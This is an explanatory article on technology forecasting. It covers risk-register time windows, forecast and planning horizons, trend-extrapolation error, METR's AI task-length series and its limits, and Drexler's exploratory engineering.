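# Forecast horizons and the risks of technologies that do not yet exist

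## What a forecast horizon is

Technology forecasting means judging what people will be able to build, whether and when they will build it, and what will follow if they do. Risk analysts use it to prepare for harms that have not yet happened, including harms from technologies that do not yet exist. A hypothetical technology is one that nobody has built, although known science or current trends give some reason to think that somebody could. Examples include AI systems well beyond today's, molecular nanotechnology (machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule), and mirror bacteria (living cells made from mirror images of the molecules that known organisms use). The forecast horizon is, roughly, how far into the future a forecasting method remains useful. Disagreements about how seriously to take hypothetical technologies are often partly disagreements about where this horizon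 lies.

A risk register lists bad events that a country or organisation might face, with a likelihood and an impact for each. Each likelihood has to refer to a period, since a 3% chance of a flood this year is a much greater risk than a 3% chance this century. The period the compilers choose affects which risks look large. A technology that arrives in eight years and causes a disaster in the ninth will score close to zero over a five-year period, however bad the disaster.

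### The two-year window in the British register

British officials and parliamentarians have argued about this choice in public. The government keeps an internal register, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and publishes an external version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (July 2026). Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the NSRA excludes emerging risks beyond a two-year horizon and any risk with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

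The claim about two years was nearly right in 2021, when a House of Lords committee examined the NSRA. Officials were then scoring every risk over two years, according to the committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible, defended the practice, saying that a shorter period allows a more detailed account of each risk, while a longer one makes it less certain how the risk will develop. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". The committee asked for a five-year window and a further 15-year assessment of several groups of risks, including chronic risks, low-likelihood risks and the most significant risks.

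The UK Government accepted part of this in its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), agreeing to measure risks over periods of up to five years where appropriate. It made an exception for malicious risks, such as terrorism, for which it considered uncertainty "unacceptably high beyond 2 years". Its *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) uses five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and severe weather, and two for malicious ones. The Government kept the same split in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), explaining that malicious threats can change much more quickly. UKHSA's separate *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) also covers the next five years.

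So the statement by Mengesha and colleagues is out of date for everything except deliberate attacks. The works they cite for it date from 2018 and 2021, before the change. Their floor of 1 in 100,000 is based on the same two works, but the public likelihood scale shows no floor. Its lowest band covers everything under 0.2%. "Excludes" is also a little too strong. A short window gives a slow-moving risk a low score rather than removing it from the list, though this may well have the same effect on budgets.

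Longer-term dangers now go into a different document, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 continuing challenges, including the use and capability of AI and the expansion of engineering biology. Officials did not give these risks probabilities, because they judged traditional probabilistic assessment less effective for systemic and enduring problems. They held workshops on possible futures, and advise readers to follow a scenario from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. A further register covers AI alone and, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

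A sudden disaster from a technology that does not yet exist is hard to place in this arrangement. It is a discrete emergency, like a flood or a power cut, but it lies outside the period over which officials score such emergencies. The chronic analysis extends far enough ahead, but it covers gradual damage and assigns no likelihoods.

### Range, forecast horizon and planning horizon

Hargreaves and Vallance were probably arguing about different questions. Hargreaves was talking about how far ahead officials can see, while Vallance seems to have been talking about how far ahead they need to look. People use "horizon" for both, and for a third, simpler idea.

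The **forecast range** is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast made in 2026 about 2046 has a range of twenty years, however accurate it is. Many authors call this the horizon. Luke Muehlhauser does so in his 2019 review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when he describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement as having forecasting horizons of 1 to 25 years. He means that Tetlock asked experts about dates up to 25 years away, regardless of whether anybody could answer the questions.

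A method's **forecast horizon** is the range beyond which it no longer beats a stated baseline or accuracy threshold. Owen Petchey and colleagues (2015) developed the idea for ecology in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*. They choose a measure of forecast quality, such as the correlation between predicted and observed numbers of a species, set the lowest quality that would still be useful, and plot quality against range. The horizon is the point at which the curve drops below that threshold. They also apply the idea to distance in space and between species. A model fitted to one place may fail a certain number of kilometres away, and a model fitted to one species may fail for a distant relative.

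A forecast horizon depends on the method, the quantity being forecast and the accuracy threshold, so even a fish population has no single horizon. A fishery manager who needs to know the stock to within 10% has a shorter horizon than a colleague who only needs to know whether it will rise or fall, even if both use the same model. Measuring a horizon also requires many past forecasts at each range, along with their outcomes. No such records exist for a technology that nobody has built, so analysts have to base any horizon for it on comparable cases or on argument.

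The **planning horizon** is how far ahead one must look in order to make today's decision well. Operations researchers, who study how to run stocks, factories and transport cheaply, found that this distance can be surprisingly short. Harvey Wagner and Thomson Whitin (1958), in *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model*, considered a firm that must decide when to order goods and how many. Suppose a shop starts with empty shelves. It pays £100 for every delivery, whatever the size, and £1 for each unit it carries over from one month to the next. It expects to sell 20 units in month one, 40 in month two and 70 in month three, and it must meet all of this demand. The possible plans cost as follows:

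| Deliveries in | Delivery cost | Storage cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 only | £100 | £40 + £140 | £280 |
| Months 1 and 2 | £200 | £70 | £270 |
| Months 1 and 3 | £200 | £40 | £240 |
| Months 1, 2 and 3 | £300 | £0 | £300 |

The shop should take 60 units now and order again in month three. Wagner and Whitin proved that when the cheapest plan calls for a fresh delivery in the last month considered, and the costs stay the same from month to month, sales after that month cannot change the earlier orders. Demand in month four could be nothing or ten thousand units and the shop would still be right to take 60 today. Its planning horizon is three months. (Many operations researchers call this date the forecast horizon, which adds to the confusion.)

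Now suppose the shop's sales forecasts are more accurate than the guess "same as last month" for only two months ahead. The forecast horizon is then shorter than the planning horizon, so the shop has to place part of its order without a useful forecast. If the forecasts were good for six months, those for the last three months would not help with today's order.

When officials refused to go beyond two years for malicious risks in the NSRA, they set the window by their forecast horizon, while their critics were thinking of the planning horizon. One critic, the astronomer Lord Rees, objected in a January 2023 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023) that two-year likelihoods are not enough for threats that grow year on year, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks. He suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead. Defences that take a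 decade to put in place do require a planning horizon of at least a decade, whether or not anybody can forecast that far. Officials who end the register at the forecast horizon still make the longer-range decision, but by default and without recording it. However, they may be unable to forecast twenty years ahead even if they need to, and inventing a likelihood might be worse than leaving it blank.

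### Baselines and calibration

The definition of a forecast horizon depends on a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" against which other forecasts are scored. Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline because, as Open Philanthropy's review points out, a forecaster can be right very often by predicting only easy things, such as that world population in ten years will exceed five billion. When the possible answers are fixed in advance, the baseline can be random guessing. Tetlock asked whether a state's borders would stay the same, expand or contract, and a random guesser would get a third of such questions right on average.

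A standard way to make the comparison is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a town where it rains on 30% of days. The rule "always say 30%" scores

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

Suppose a weather service scores 0.08 one day ahead, 0.15 four days ahead and 0.21 ten days ahead, and the baseline scores 0.21 at each range. The service's skill, defined as one minus its score divided by the baseline's score, is then 0.62, 0.29 and 0. Its forecast horizon against this baseline is ten days, where its skill reaches zero. For a farmer who needs a skill of at least 0.29, the service's horizon is four days.

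People often mistake calibration for skill. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. The rule "always say 30%" is perfectly calibrated in our town but has no skill, because it never separates the wet days from the dry ones. Good calibration therefore does not show that a forecast lies inside its horizon. It still matters, because people who act on a stated probability need such events to happen about that often. Checking calibration requires forecasters to state numbers, since someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50% confidence but overconfident if she claimed 90%.

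Official likelihoods are numbers, so in principle one could check their calibration too, but in practice this is feasible only for the more common risks. If a register listed twenty risks, each with a likelihood under 0.2% in five years, its compilers should expect at most one such event in 125 years on average. A catastrophe from a new technology would usually fall in this band, if it were scored at all.

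### How far a technology is from the present

A forecast's range is the number of years ahead it covers. For technologies, it also helps to consider how much of the technology already exists and what kind of evidence supports the rest.

| Distance from the present | Example | What a forecaster can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | mRNA vaccines | Records of actual use |
| In development | ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France | Working parts, budgets, schedules |
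| Extrapolated from a trend | AI systems more capable than any now running | A measured rate of improvement |
| Permitted by known science | Mirror bacteria | Calculation from established chemistry and biology |
| Dependent on unknown science | A machine that shields its contents from gravity | Very little, since no accepted theory offers a mechanism |

Strictly speaking, a hypothetical technology is one that a trend points to or that known science permits. A reactor under construction is better described as unfinished. Gravity shielding does not qualify because nothing known gives a reason to expect it, and any probability a forecaster assigned to it would reflect little more than the forecaster's temperament.

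The evidence differs in kind as well as in amount from the top of the table to the bottom. An analyst can count cases for mRNA vaccines but not for mirror bacteria, because none exist. The table does not rank technologies by danger. It also does not predict the order in which they will arrive, because a trend can stall for decades and a laboratory can make something that no trend pointed to. A technology can fit in two rows. Some people expect much more capable AI because measured performance has kept rising, and others because the human brain shows that matter can support general intelligence. The second argument would still hold if the trend broke, but it cannot be used to estimate a date.

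### Four questions in one forecast

A forecast such as "this technology is a serious risk by 2045" combines judgments about whether the technology can be built, whether anyone will build it, when, and what harm would follow. These judgments need different evidence. Physicists and biologists can say most about whether it can be built, while whether anyone will build it depends on money, motives and law. For example, engineers have had good grounds since the Apollo landings to think a permanently crewed Moon base is possible, but nobody has built one. A forecaster who predicted in 1970 that there would be a base by 2000 may have been entirely right about the engineering, but was wrong that anyone would build it by then.

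One can write the separation as a product:

P(harm by year T) = P(possible) × P(built by T, if possible) × P(harm by T, if built by T)

The middle term covers both whether the technology will be developed and by when, and it usually grows as T moves further away. Consider two analysts who both put the chance of a disaster from some technology by 2045 at 2.4%. The first gives the technology an 80% chance of being possible, a 30% chance of being ready in time if it is, and a 10% chance of then causing a disaster (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1). The second puts these chances at 10%, 30% and 80% (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8). The two should want different things done. The obvious next step for the second analyst is a feasibility study, because a negative result would remove almost all of the risk. Such a study would settle little for the first, and work on making the technology safe looks more useful. Readers cannot see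 this difference in a register that prints only the final percentage.

British officials already split up likelihood in a similar way for malicious risks. Under the UK Government's 2023 method, they assess an attacker's intent, the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into one score. An attacker has no present capability to use a weapon that nobody has built. Unless somebody expects to build the weapon within two years, the score will be low even if intent and vulnerability are high, and it will stay low until shortly before the weapon appears.

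### How a risk accumulates

The year T matters for another reason. The UK Government's method defines likelihood as the chance that a scenario occurs at least once in the window, and this chance grows with the length of the window even if the danger itself never changes. Let p be the probability of the event in any one year, and suppose that p is constant and that the years are independent of each other. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p. The chance of getting through T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times, so the probability of at least one event is

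1 − (1 − p)^T.

With p at 1% and T at 100 years, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Adding a hundred 1% chances would give 100%, which is too high because the sum counts a century with two disasters twice. The last column below shows which of the 2026 register's five likelihood bands each result falls in.

| Window | Probability of at least one event, at 1% a year | Likelihood score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
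| 2 years | 2.0% | 3 |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 3 |
| 20 years | 18.2% | 4 |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 5 |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 5 |

The same danger moves from the middle of the scale to the top only because the window is longer. This is a problem for a register with two windows, because officials score malicious and non-malicious risks on one scale so that readers can compare them. A score of 4 begins at a probability of 5% over the whole window. An accident reaches that threshold with a yearly probability of about 1.0% over five years, and an attack reaches it with about 2.5% over two. An attack and an accident with the same score are therefore not equally likely in a given year. Vallance had warned the Lords committee that differences in how officials calculate the two kinds of likelihood could skew planning and funding, and separate windows seem to add to the problem.

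The formula can also extend an official figure to a longer period. The UK Government's 2026 guide puts the likelihood of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5–25% over five years. If the yearly rate stayed the same for twenty years, the range would rise to 18.5–68.4%, and the gap between the low and high estimates would grow from 20 to about 50 percentage points.

The assumption of a constant rate is wrong for a hypothetical technology, because the rate is zero until somebody builds it. The general formula, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T), allows a different risk, p, for each year. Suppose a technology will arrive in exactly ten years and then carry a 1% yearly risk of disaster. The probability of disaster is zero over a two-year or five-year window and 9.6% over a twenty-year window. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute made a related point to the House of Lords committee when they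 asked for an assessment of each risk's "velocity", the speed at which it can go from unlikely to likely.

A forecast over a longer window also rests on weaker knowledge, as Hargreaves said. Suppose an analyst does not know that the yearly rate is 1%, but thinks it equally likely to be 2% or zero, perhaps because the technology may turn out to be impossible. Her estimate for next year is still 1%. Over two years, her estimate differs from the one based on a known 1% rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point, so an official working over that period could ignore the distinction. Over a century, her estimate is half of 1 − 0.98^100, or 43.4%, compared with 63.4% for the known rate. Waiting does little to resolve the uncertainty, since ten years without the event are likely under either rate.

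## Extending a trend and how its error grows

If a technology becomes dangerous only once somebody has built it, a forecaster needs to estimate when that will happen. The usual method is trend extrapolation, which means measuring a rate of change and extending it beyond the data. The best-known example is Moore's law, named after Intel founder Gordon Moore, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. People now also apply the name to any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which comes from the engineer Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production, links cost to output instead of time. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of making one falls by a constant percentage.

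Suppose a battery costs £100, manufacturers double their total output every two years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Wright's law, which relates cost to total output, predicts that the battery will cost £26 after twelve years and six doublings. Moore's law, which relates cost to time, gives the same prediction because the cost falls by 20% every two years. The two predictions differ only if output starts to grow at a different rate. If each doubling came to take four years, Wright's law would predict £51 after twelve years, while Moore's law would still predict £26.

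### Moore's law with noise

Costs change unevenly, and some do not fall at all. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Nuclear electricity in the United States has become two or three times as expensive since the early plants, while the price of a watt of solar panel capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) makes these comparisons and examines how far a forecaster could have trusted such trends at the time.

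One model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Taking logarithms turns a constant percentage fall into a constant yearly step, called the drift. Each year the log cost moves by the drift plus a random shock, and K is the typical size of the shock. If K is 0.10, the cost usually ends the year within about 10% of where the drift alone would have put it. Shocks are permanent in this model because each year's step starts from the current cost. Someone who fits a straight line through the data assumes instead that the cost returns to the line after a bad year.

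The forecasting rule is simple. Take the last m yearly changes, average them to estimate the drift, and add that average to today's log cost once for each year of the forecast range, τ. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error of this forecast is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the last bracket is the accumulated effect of future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², and these variances add up, so τ years contribute τK². The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster applies the same mistaken drift in every year of the forecast, which multiplies the error by τ and the squared error by τ². The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) arises because the forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes, and a short record can make a technology look steadier than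 it is. This factor would disappear if the true K were known.

Error in the drift makes up most of the forecast error once τ exceeds m, that is, once the forecast covers a longer period than the past record. The table gives the typical error for K = 0.10, calculated as the square root of the expected squared error and converted back from logarithms.

| Yearly changes in the record | Forecast range | Typical error, as a factor |
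|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 years | 1.3 |
| 20 | 20 years | 1.95 |
| 5 | 5 years | 1.6 |
| 5 | 20 years | 4.1 |

For example, with twenty changes and a range of twenty years, the last bracket is 20 + 20 = 40. Multiplying by 19/17 and by 0.01 gives 0.447. The square root of that is a log error of 0.67, or a factor of 1.95, so the cost would typically be about double or half the forecast.

The formula also gives a forecast horizon for any required accuracy. A planner who can tolerate a typical error of a factor of two can forecast about 21 years ahead with twenty changes on record, but only about nine years ahead with five. There is no such limit when the trend forecast is compared with a "no change" forecast, which assumes that the cost will stay where it is. Future shocks add the same squared error to both forecasts. The remaining squared error is the true drift squared times τ² for "no change"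 and K²/m times τ² for the trend forecast. Both grow at the same rate, so whichever forecast is better for next year is better at every range. With K at 0.10 and five changes on record, the trend forecast is better only if the technology improves by more than about 4.5% a year.

### Testing the formula on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. At each date they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, forecast the cost in every later year on record, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This method, called hindcasting, produced 6,391 forecasts at ranges of up to 20 years. The forecasts are far from independent, since those for the same technology overlap, and long records contribute a disproportionate number of them.

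Errors grew with forecast range much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good years tend to follow good years, so shocks accumulate instead of partly cancelling. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and found that 0.63 fits the errors well at nearly every range. But they chose that value to fit the errors, and averaging estimates from the individual records gives only about 0.25, so the corrected model is better at describing the size of past errors than at explaining them.

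Doubling the squared error raises the four figures in the table to about 1.5, 2.6, 1.9 and 7.4. A technology with a drift of 0.10 a year also improves by a factor of 7.4 in twenty years, so a forecaster with only five changes on record would have a typical error as large as all the progress being forecast. Errors fell as Farmer and Lafond extended the record from 4 changes to 16, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable. The technologies that improved fastest also tended to have the largest shocks, so a fast trend is not safer to extend than a slow one.

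Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies from an initial 66 by dropping 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. They applied this test to each complete record, including the years they were going to forecast, which nobody making a forecast in 1970 could have done. The hindcasts therefore show how well one can forecast technologies that went on to improve, but not how often a promising technology fails to improve. Farmer and Lafond cite experience with many other technologies when they put the chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%, but they had kept those technologies in the sample because they improved.

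It is less clear whether the selection makes the errors look too small. The model allows for a cost that rises and falls without any trend, so it might have fitted some of the 13 excluded technologies well. The selection mostly removes trends that reversed. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis on random halves of the 53 and got similar results, but this cannot show what restoring the 13 would do. Even among the 53, progress was somewhat slower than forecast at ranges beyond 11 years, and including the 13 would probably widen the gap.

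### Does cost follow time or output?

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) similarly tests Wright's law on 51 products and technologies. An experience curve plots unit cost against total past output. The paper's error formula again combines future shocks with error in an estimated rate. Here the rate is how cost responds to output, so the error it adds to the forecast depends on how output grew in the past data and how much it will grow over the forecast period.

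If output has always grown by the same percentage a year and continues to do so, the growth rates cancel and the formula becomes the one for Moore's law with K known. Wright's law has an advantage when output has grown erratically, because the forecaster can then compare how costs changed in years of fast and slow growth. In most of the records output grew smoothly, and the two laws forecast about equally well.

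Smooth records are therefore least informative about the case where the laws disagree. We could not tell from twelve years of steady growth in battery output whether £26 or £51 was the better forecast after a slowdown. A government deciding whether to subsidise battery factories needs to know which law holds, because under Moore's law the subsidy would not affect cost. It can rely on Wright's law for this decision only if higher output causes lower costs. Some of the causation may run the other way, because cheaper products attract more buyers. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it aside. They also assume that the forecaster knows future output, though in practice the forecaster has to predict that too.

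### Extending METR's trend for AI

AI has no unit cost that measures what risk analysts worry about, so forecasters have looked for another trend to extend. The most widely used series comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, and began with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the AI completes half the time. "Horizon" here refers to the size of a task, not to how far ahead anyone can forecast.

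METR times people on a set of software tasks, or uses an expert's estimate of the time when too few people succeed. It then has each AI attempt the tasks several times, fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that it was 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

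Going from 12 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes 7.4 doublings, a factor of 167. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimates the series and gives a doubling time of 89 days for AIs released since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and 196 days since 2019. The middle row below shows when the trend would reach 2,000 hours at each of these rates, in years after February 2026. The other rows start from 5 and 66 hours, the ends of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

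| Starting value | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 12 hours | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 66 hours | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

This calculation is illustrative. The doubling times predate March 2026, when METR corrected an error in its statistical model and lowered the values for recent AIs by up to 20%. A more serious problem is that the target is far outside the range METR can measure. On its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. For the January series, it had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best AIs could do almost all of it.

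Later measurements do not settle the matter. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

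The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, but at the middle doubling time the date varies by only 1.3 years across it, because the trend is so steep. An error of a factor of two shifts the date by one doubling time, which is a few months for AI and about seven years for solar panels improving at 10% a year. The choice of doubling time matters more, moving the date by 2.2 years in the middle row.

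In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, forecasts from longer records had smaller errors, which is some reason to prefer the slower, 196-day rate. That rate rests on nearly seven years of AI releases. The 89-day rate rests on about two, so a two-year forecast reaches about as far forward as the record reaches back. But longer records help only if the rate has been stable, and there are signs that it rose around 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If that explanation is right, which the data up to early 2026 cannot settle, a forecaster who extends the 89-day rate for several years is extending a temporary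 boost.

### When the trend breaks

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for forecasting when AI systems will be able to do most economically valuable work as well as people. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers then checked and revised it. One limit of trend extrapolation, according to the report, is that it assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

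Trends can break, as when the cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks separately, but any that occurred in their 53 records contributed to the errors they observed, so their doubled error already includes the effect of ordinary breaks. It does not include reversals serious enough to put a technology among the 13 they dropped.

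The main argument for extending the trend anyway is that the alternatives have done worse. Expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, and simple extrapolation has done better than individual forecasters where researchers have scored both. Sarma and colleagues add that anyone can check the data behind a trend, and that separate trends in computing power, test scores and task length can be checked against each other. They also note that scaling laws, which relate an AI model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, have been regular over several orders of magnitude.

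A critic who expects a trend to break also has to say roughly when. Anyone who predicted each year since 2019 that METR's series was about to level off would have been wrong every time so far. Next year's prediction could still be right, but these misses show why "trends end eventually" is little help to somebody deciding what to prepare for by 2030. A better objection identifies what has been driving the trend and gives a reason to think that driver will change.

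### When an input runs short

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) raise such an objection in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into developing AI, has grown exponentially along with METR's series. Compute costs money, and spending on it cannot grow at the same rate forever.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, an AI's time horizon depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers improve those methods by running experiments, which also take compute. Since compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too. They then apply OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AIs that complete one-month tasks with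 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The historical record is limited evidence here for the same reason as with Wright's law. Compute and the time horizon have risen together so smoothly that the record cannot show what would happen if compute slowed. Whitfill and colleagues look for independent evidence in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same training methods but differ in size. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. The fit was good, though the trend flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not regard two families as decisive.

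The model also assumes that AI systems will not do so much of the research that progress speeds up without more compute, so the projected delays are less reassuring to a reader who thinks this likely. The projected dates also fit newer data poorly. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the trend reaches one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) by early 2028 even at the slowest of METR's three doubling times, before most of the projected slowdown. A compute shortage of this kind would then do little to delay that milestone, but would have more effect on later ones, such as the 2,000 hours in the table.

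### When the measurement is not the danger

Even if compute keeps growing and the trend continues, the forecast might still mislead, because METR's series is a proxy. People measure the length of software tasks because they cannot measure what risk analysts care about.

Part of the difficulty is the scale itself. METR's method assumes every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. An advance from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the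 fitting better than METR's approach did.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the series has grown exponentially. When they plotted a direct estimate of each AI's ability instead of its time horizon, and rescaled it, the result almost coincided with METR's chart. But they warn that there is no particular reason for the relation between time and difficulty to hold beyond about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. If difficulty levelled off again at some length, the measured time horizon could rise sharply with little gain in ability; if difficulty rose steeply, the time horizon could stall while AIs went on improving. Extending the chart to 2,000 hours therefore assumes both that AIs will keep improving and that the scale will keep its meaning for tasks nearly 70 times as long.

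Progress in software may also be a poor guide to progress in other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, though the data for many of them were less reliable. Nguyen and Fithian note that how long a task takes people was a poor predictor of AI success on METR's video tasks, and that a later study by other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. Timothy B. Lee points out that test tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas real jobs involve other people and shifting goals. Even overall scores that combine many tests can hide differences between types of work. Jaeho Lee of the research group Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score on Epoch's index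 but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

A proxy can either exaggerate or understate a danger. It can exaggerate because developers have an incentive to do well on published tests. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, and note that test questions sometimes turn up in training data. A proxy can understate a danger because an attacker who can try again after each failure may need a much lower success rate than the 50% that would be too low for a company that wants to hand over its accounts. An AI that succeeds at a break-in 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts.

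Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, which reduces this figure. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI tried the same METR task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An analyst worried about cyberattacks would therefore want to know how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts on realistic targets, which the 50% time horizon does not measure. Still, the analyst can check a forecast against METR's series each time a new AI appears, while no comparable series exists for mirror bacteria.

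## Judging whether an unbuilt technology is possible

When there is no trend to extend, as with mirror bacteria and molecular nanotechnology, a forecaster can still ask whether known science permits the technology. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has worked on molecular machines since around 1980, approaches this question through what he calls exploratory engineering. He studies what known physical law allows people to build, without claiming that they will build it or when. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* (2010), the process resembles the first phase of ordinary design, but its purpose is to find out what some future factory could make, rather than to prepare a thing for production.

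### A rocket on paper

Drexler's favourite example is spaceflight. Engineers in the early twentieth century could not yet build a large rocket, he points out in a passage that appears in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). But they understood how rockets work, and they could estimate the weight and strength of big aluminium structures, which was enough to show that rockets with several stages could reach orbit. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the central equation in 1903:

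gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, allowing for gravity and air resistance, and a chemical rocket's exhaust leaves at roughly 3 km/s. A single-stage rocket must therefore burn fuel until only 4.4% of its starting mass is left, and that 4.4% has to include the tanks, engines and cargo. With two stages, each supplies half the speed and can finish with 20.9% of its starting mass. If each stage's tanks and engines take up 10% of that starting mass, the remaining 10.9% is what the stage carries. Together the two stages deliver 10.9% of 10.9%, or 1.2%, so a 100-tonne rocket puts about 1.2 tonnes into orbit.

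This calculation uses only established physics. A design that depended on an undiscovered fuel would not show that the technology is possible, because nobody can predict what scientists will discover.

The design is also crude. No engineer would give both stages the same proportions in practice, but identical stages are easy to analyse, and an exploratory engineer values that more than the best performance. The result is therefore a lower bound on what people could achieve, because if this rocket can reach orbit, a refined one can presumably do better.

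It also has a wide margin. If the tanks and engines weighed 15% instead of 10%, the rocket would still deliver about 345 kg, four times the mass of the first Sputnik. Ordinary engineers have to keep margins small because margins cost money and a competitor may manage with less. Exploratory engineers have no customers, so their designs can be wasteful.

Finally, the argument shows only that some rocket can reach orbit. Sputnik flew 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, on a missile the Soviet Union had developed to carry nuclear warheads. No one could have derived that date or that motive from the equation.

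Drexler has described the method in similar terms throughout his career. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986, reissued in 2006 as *Engines of Creation 2.0*), he separated what is possible from what is achievable and what is desirable. An appendix to his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), sets out the method as "theoretical applied science". A column on Nanotechnology Now describes this as a bridge between the scientist's untested theory and the engineer's trusted formula. In a later version, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler defines the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the "time-bound consequences of human actions". Under this last definition, the method cannot predict when a technology will arrive.

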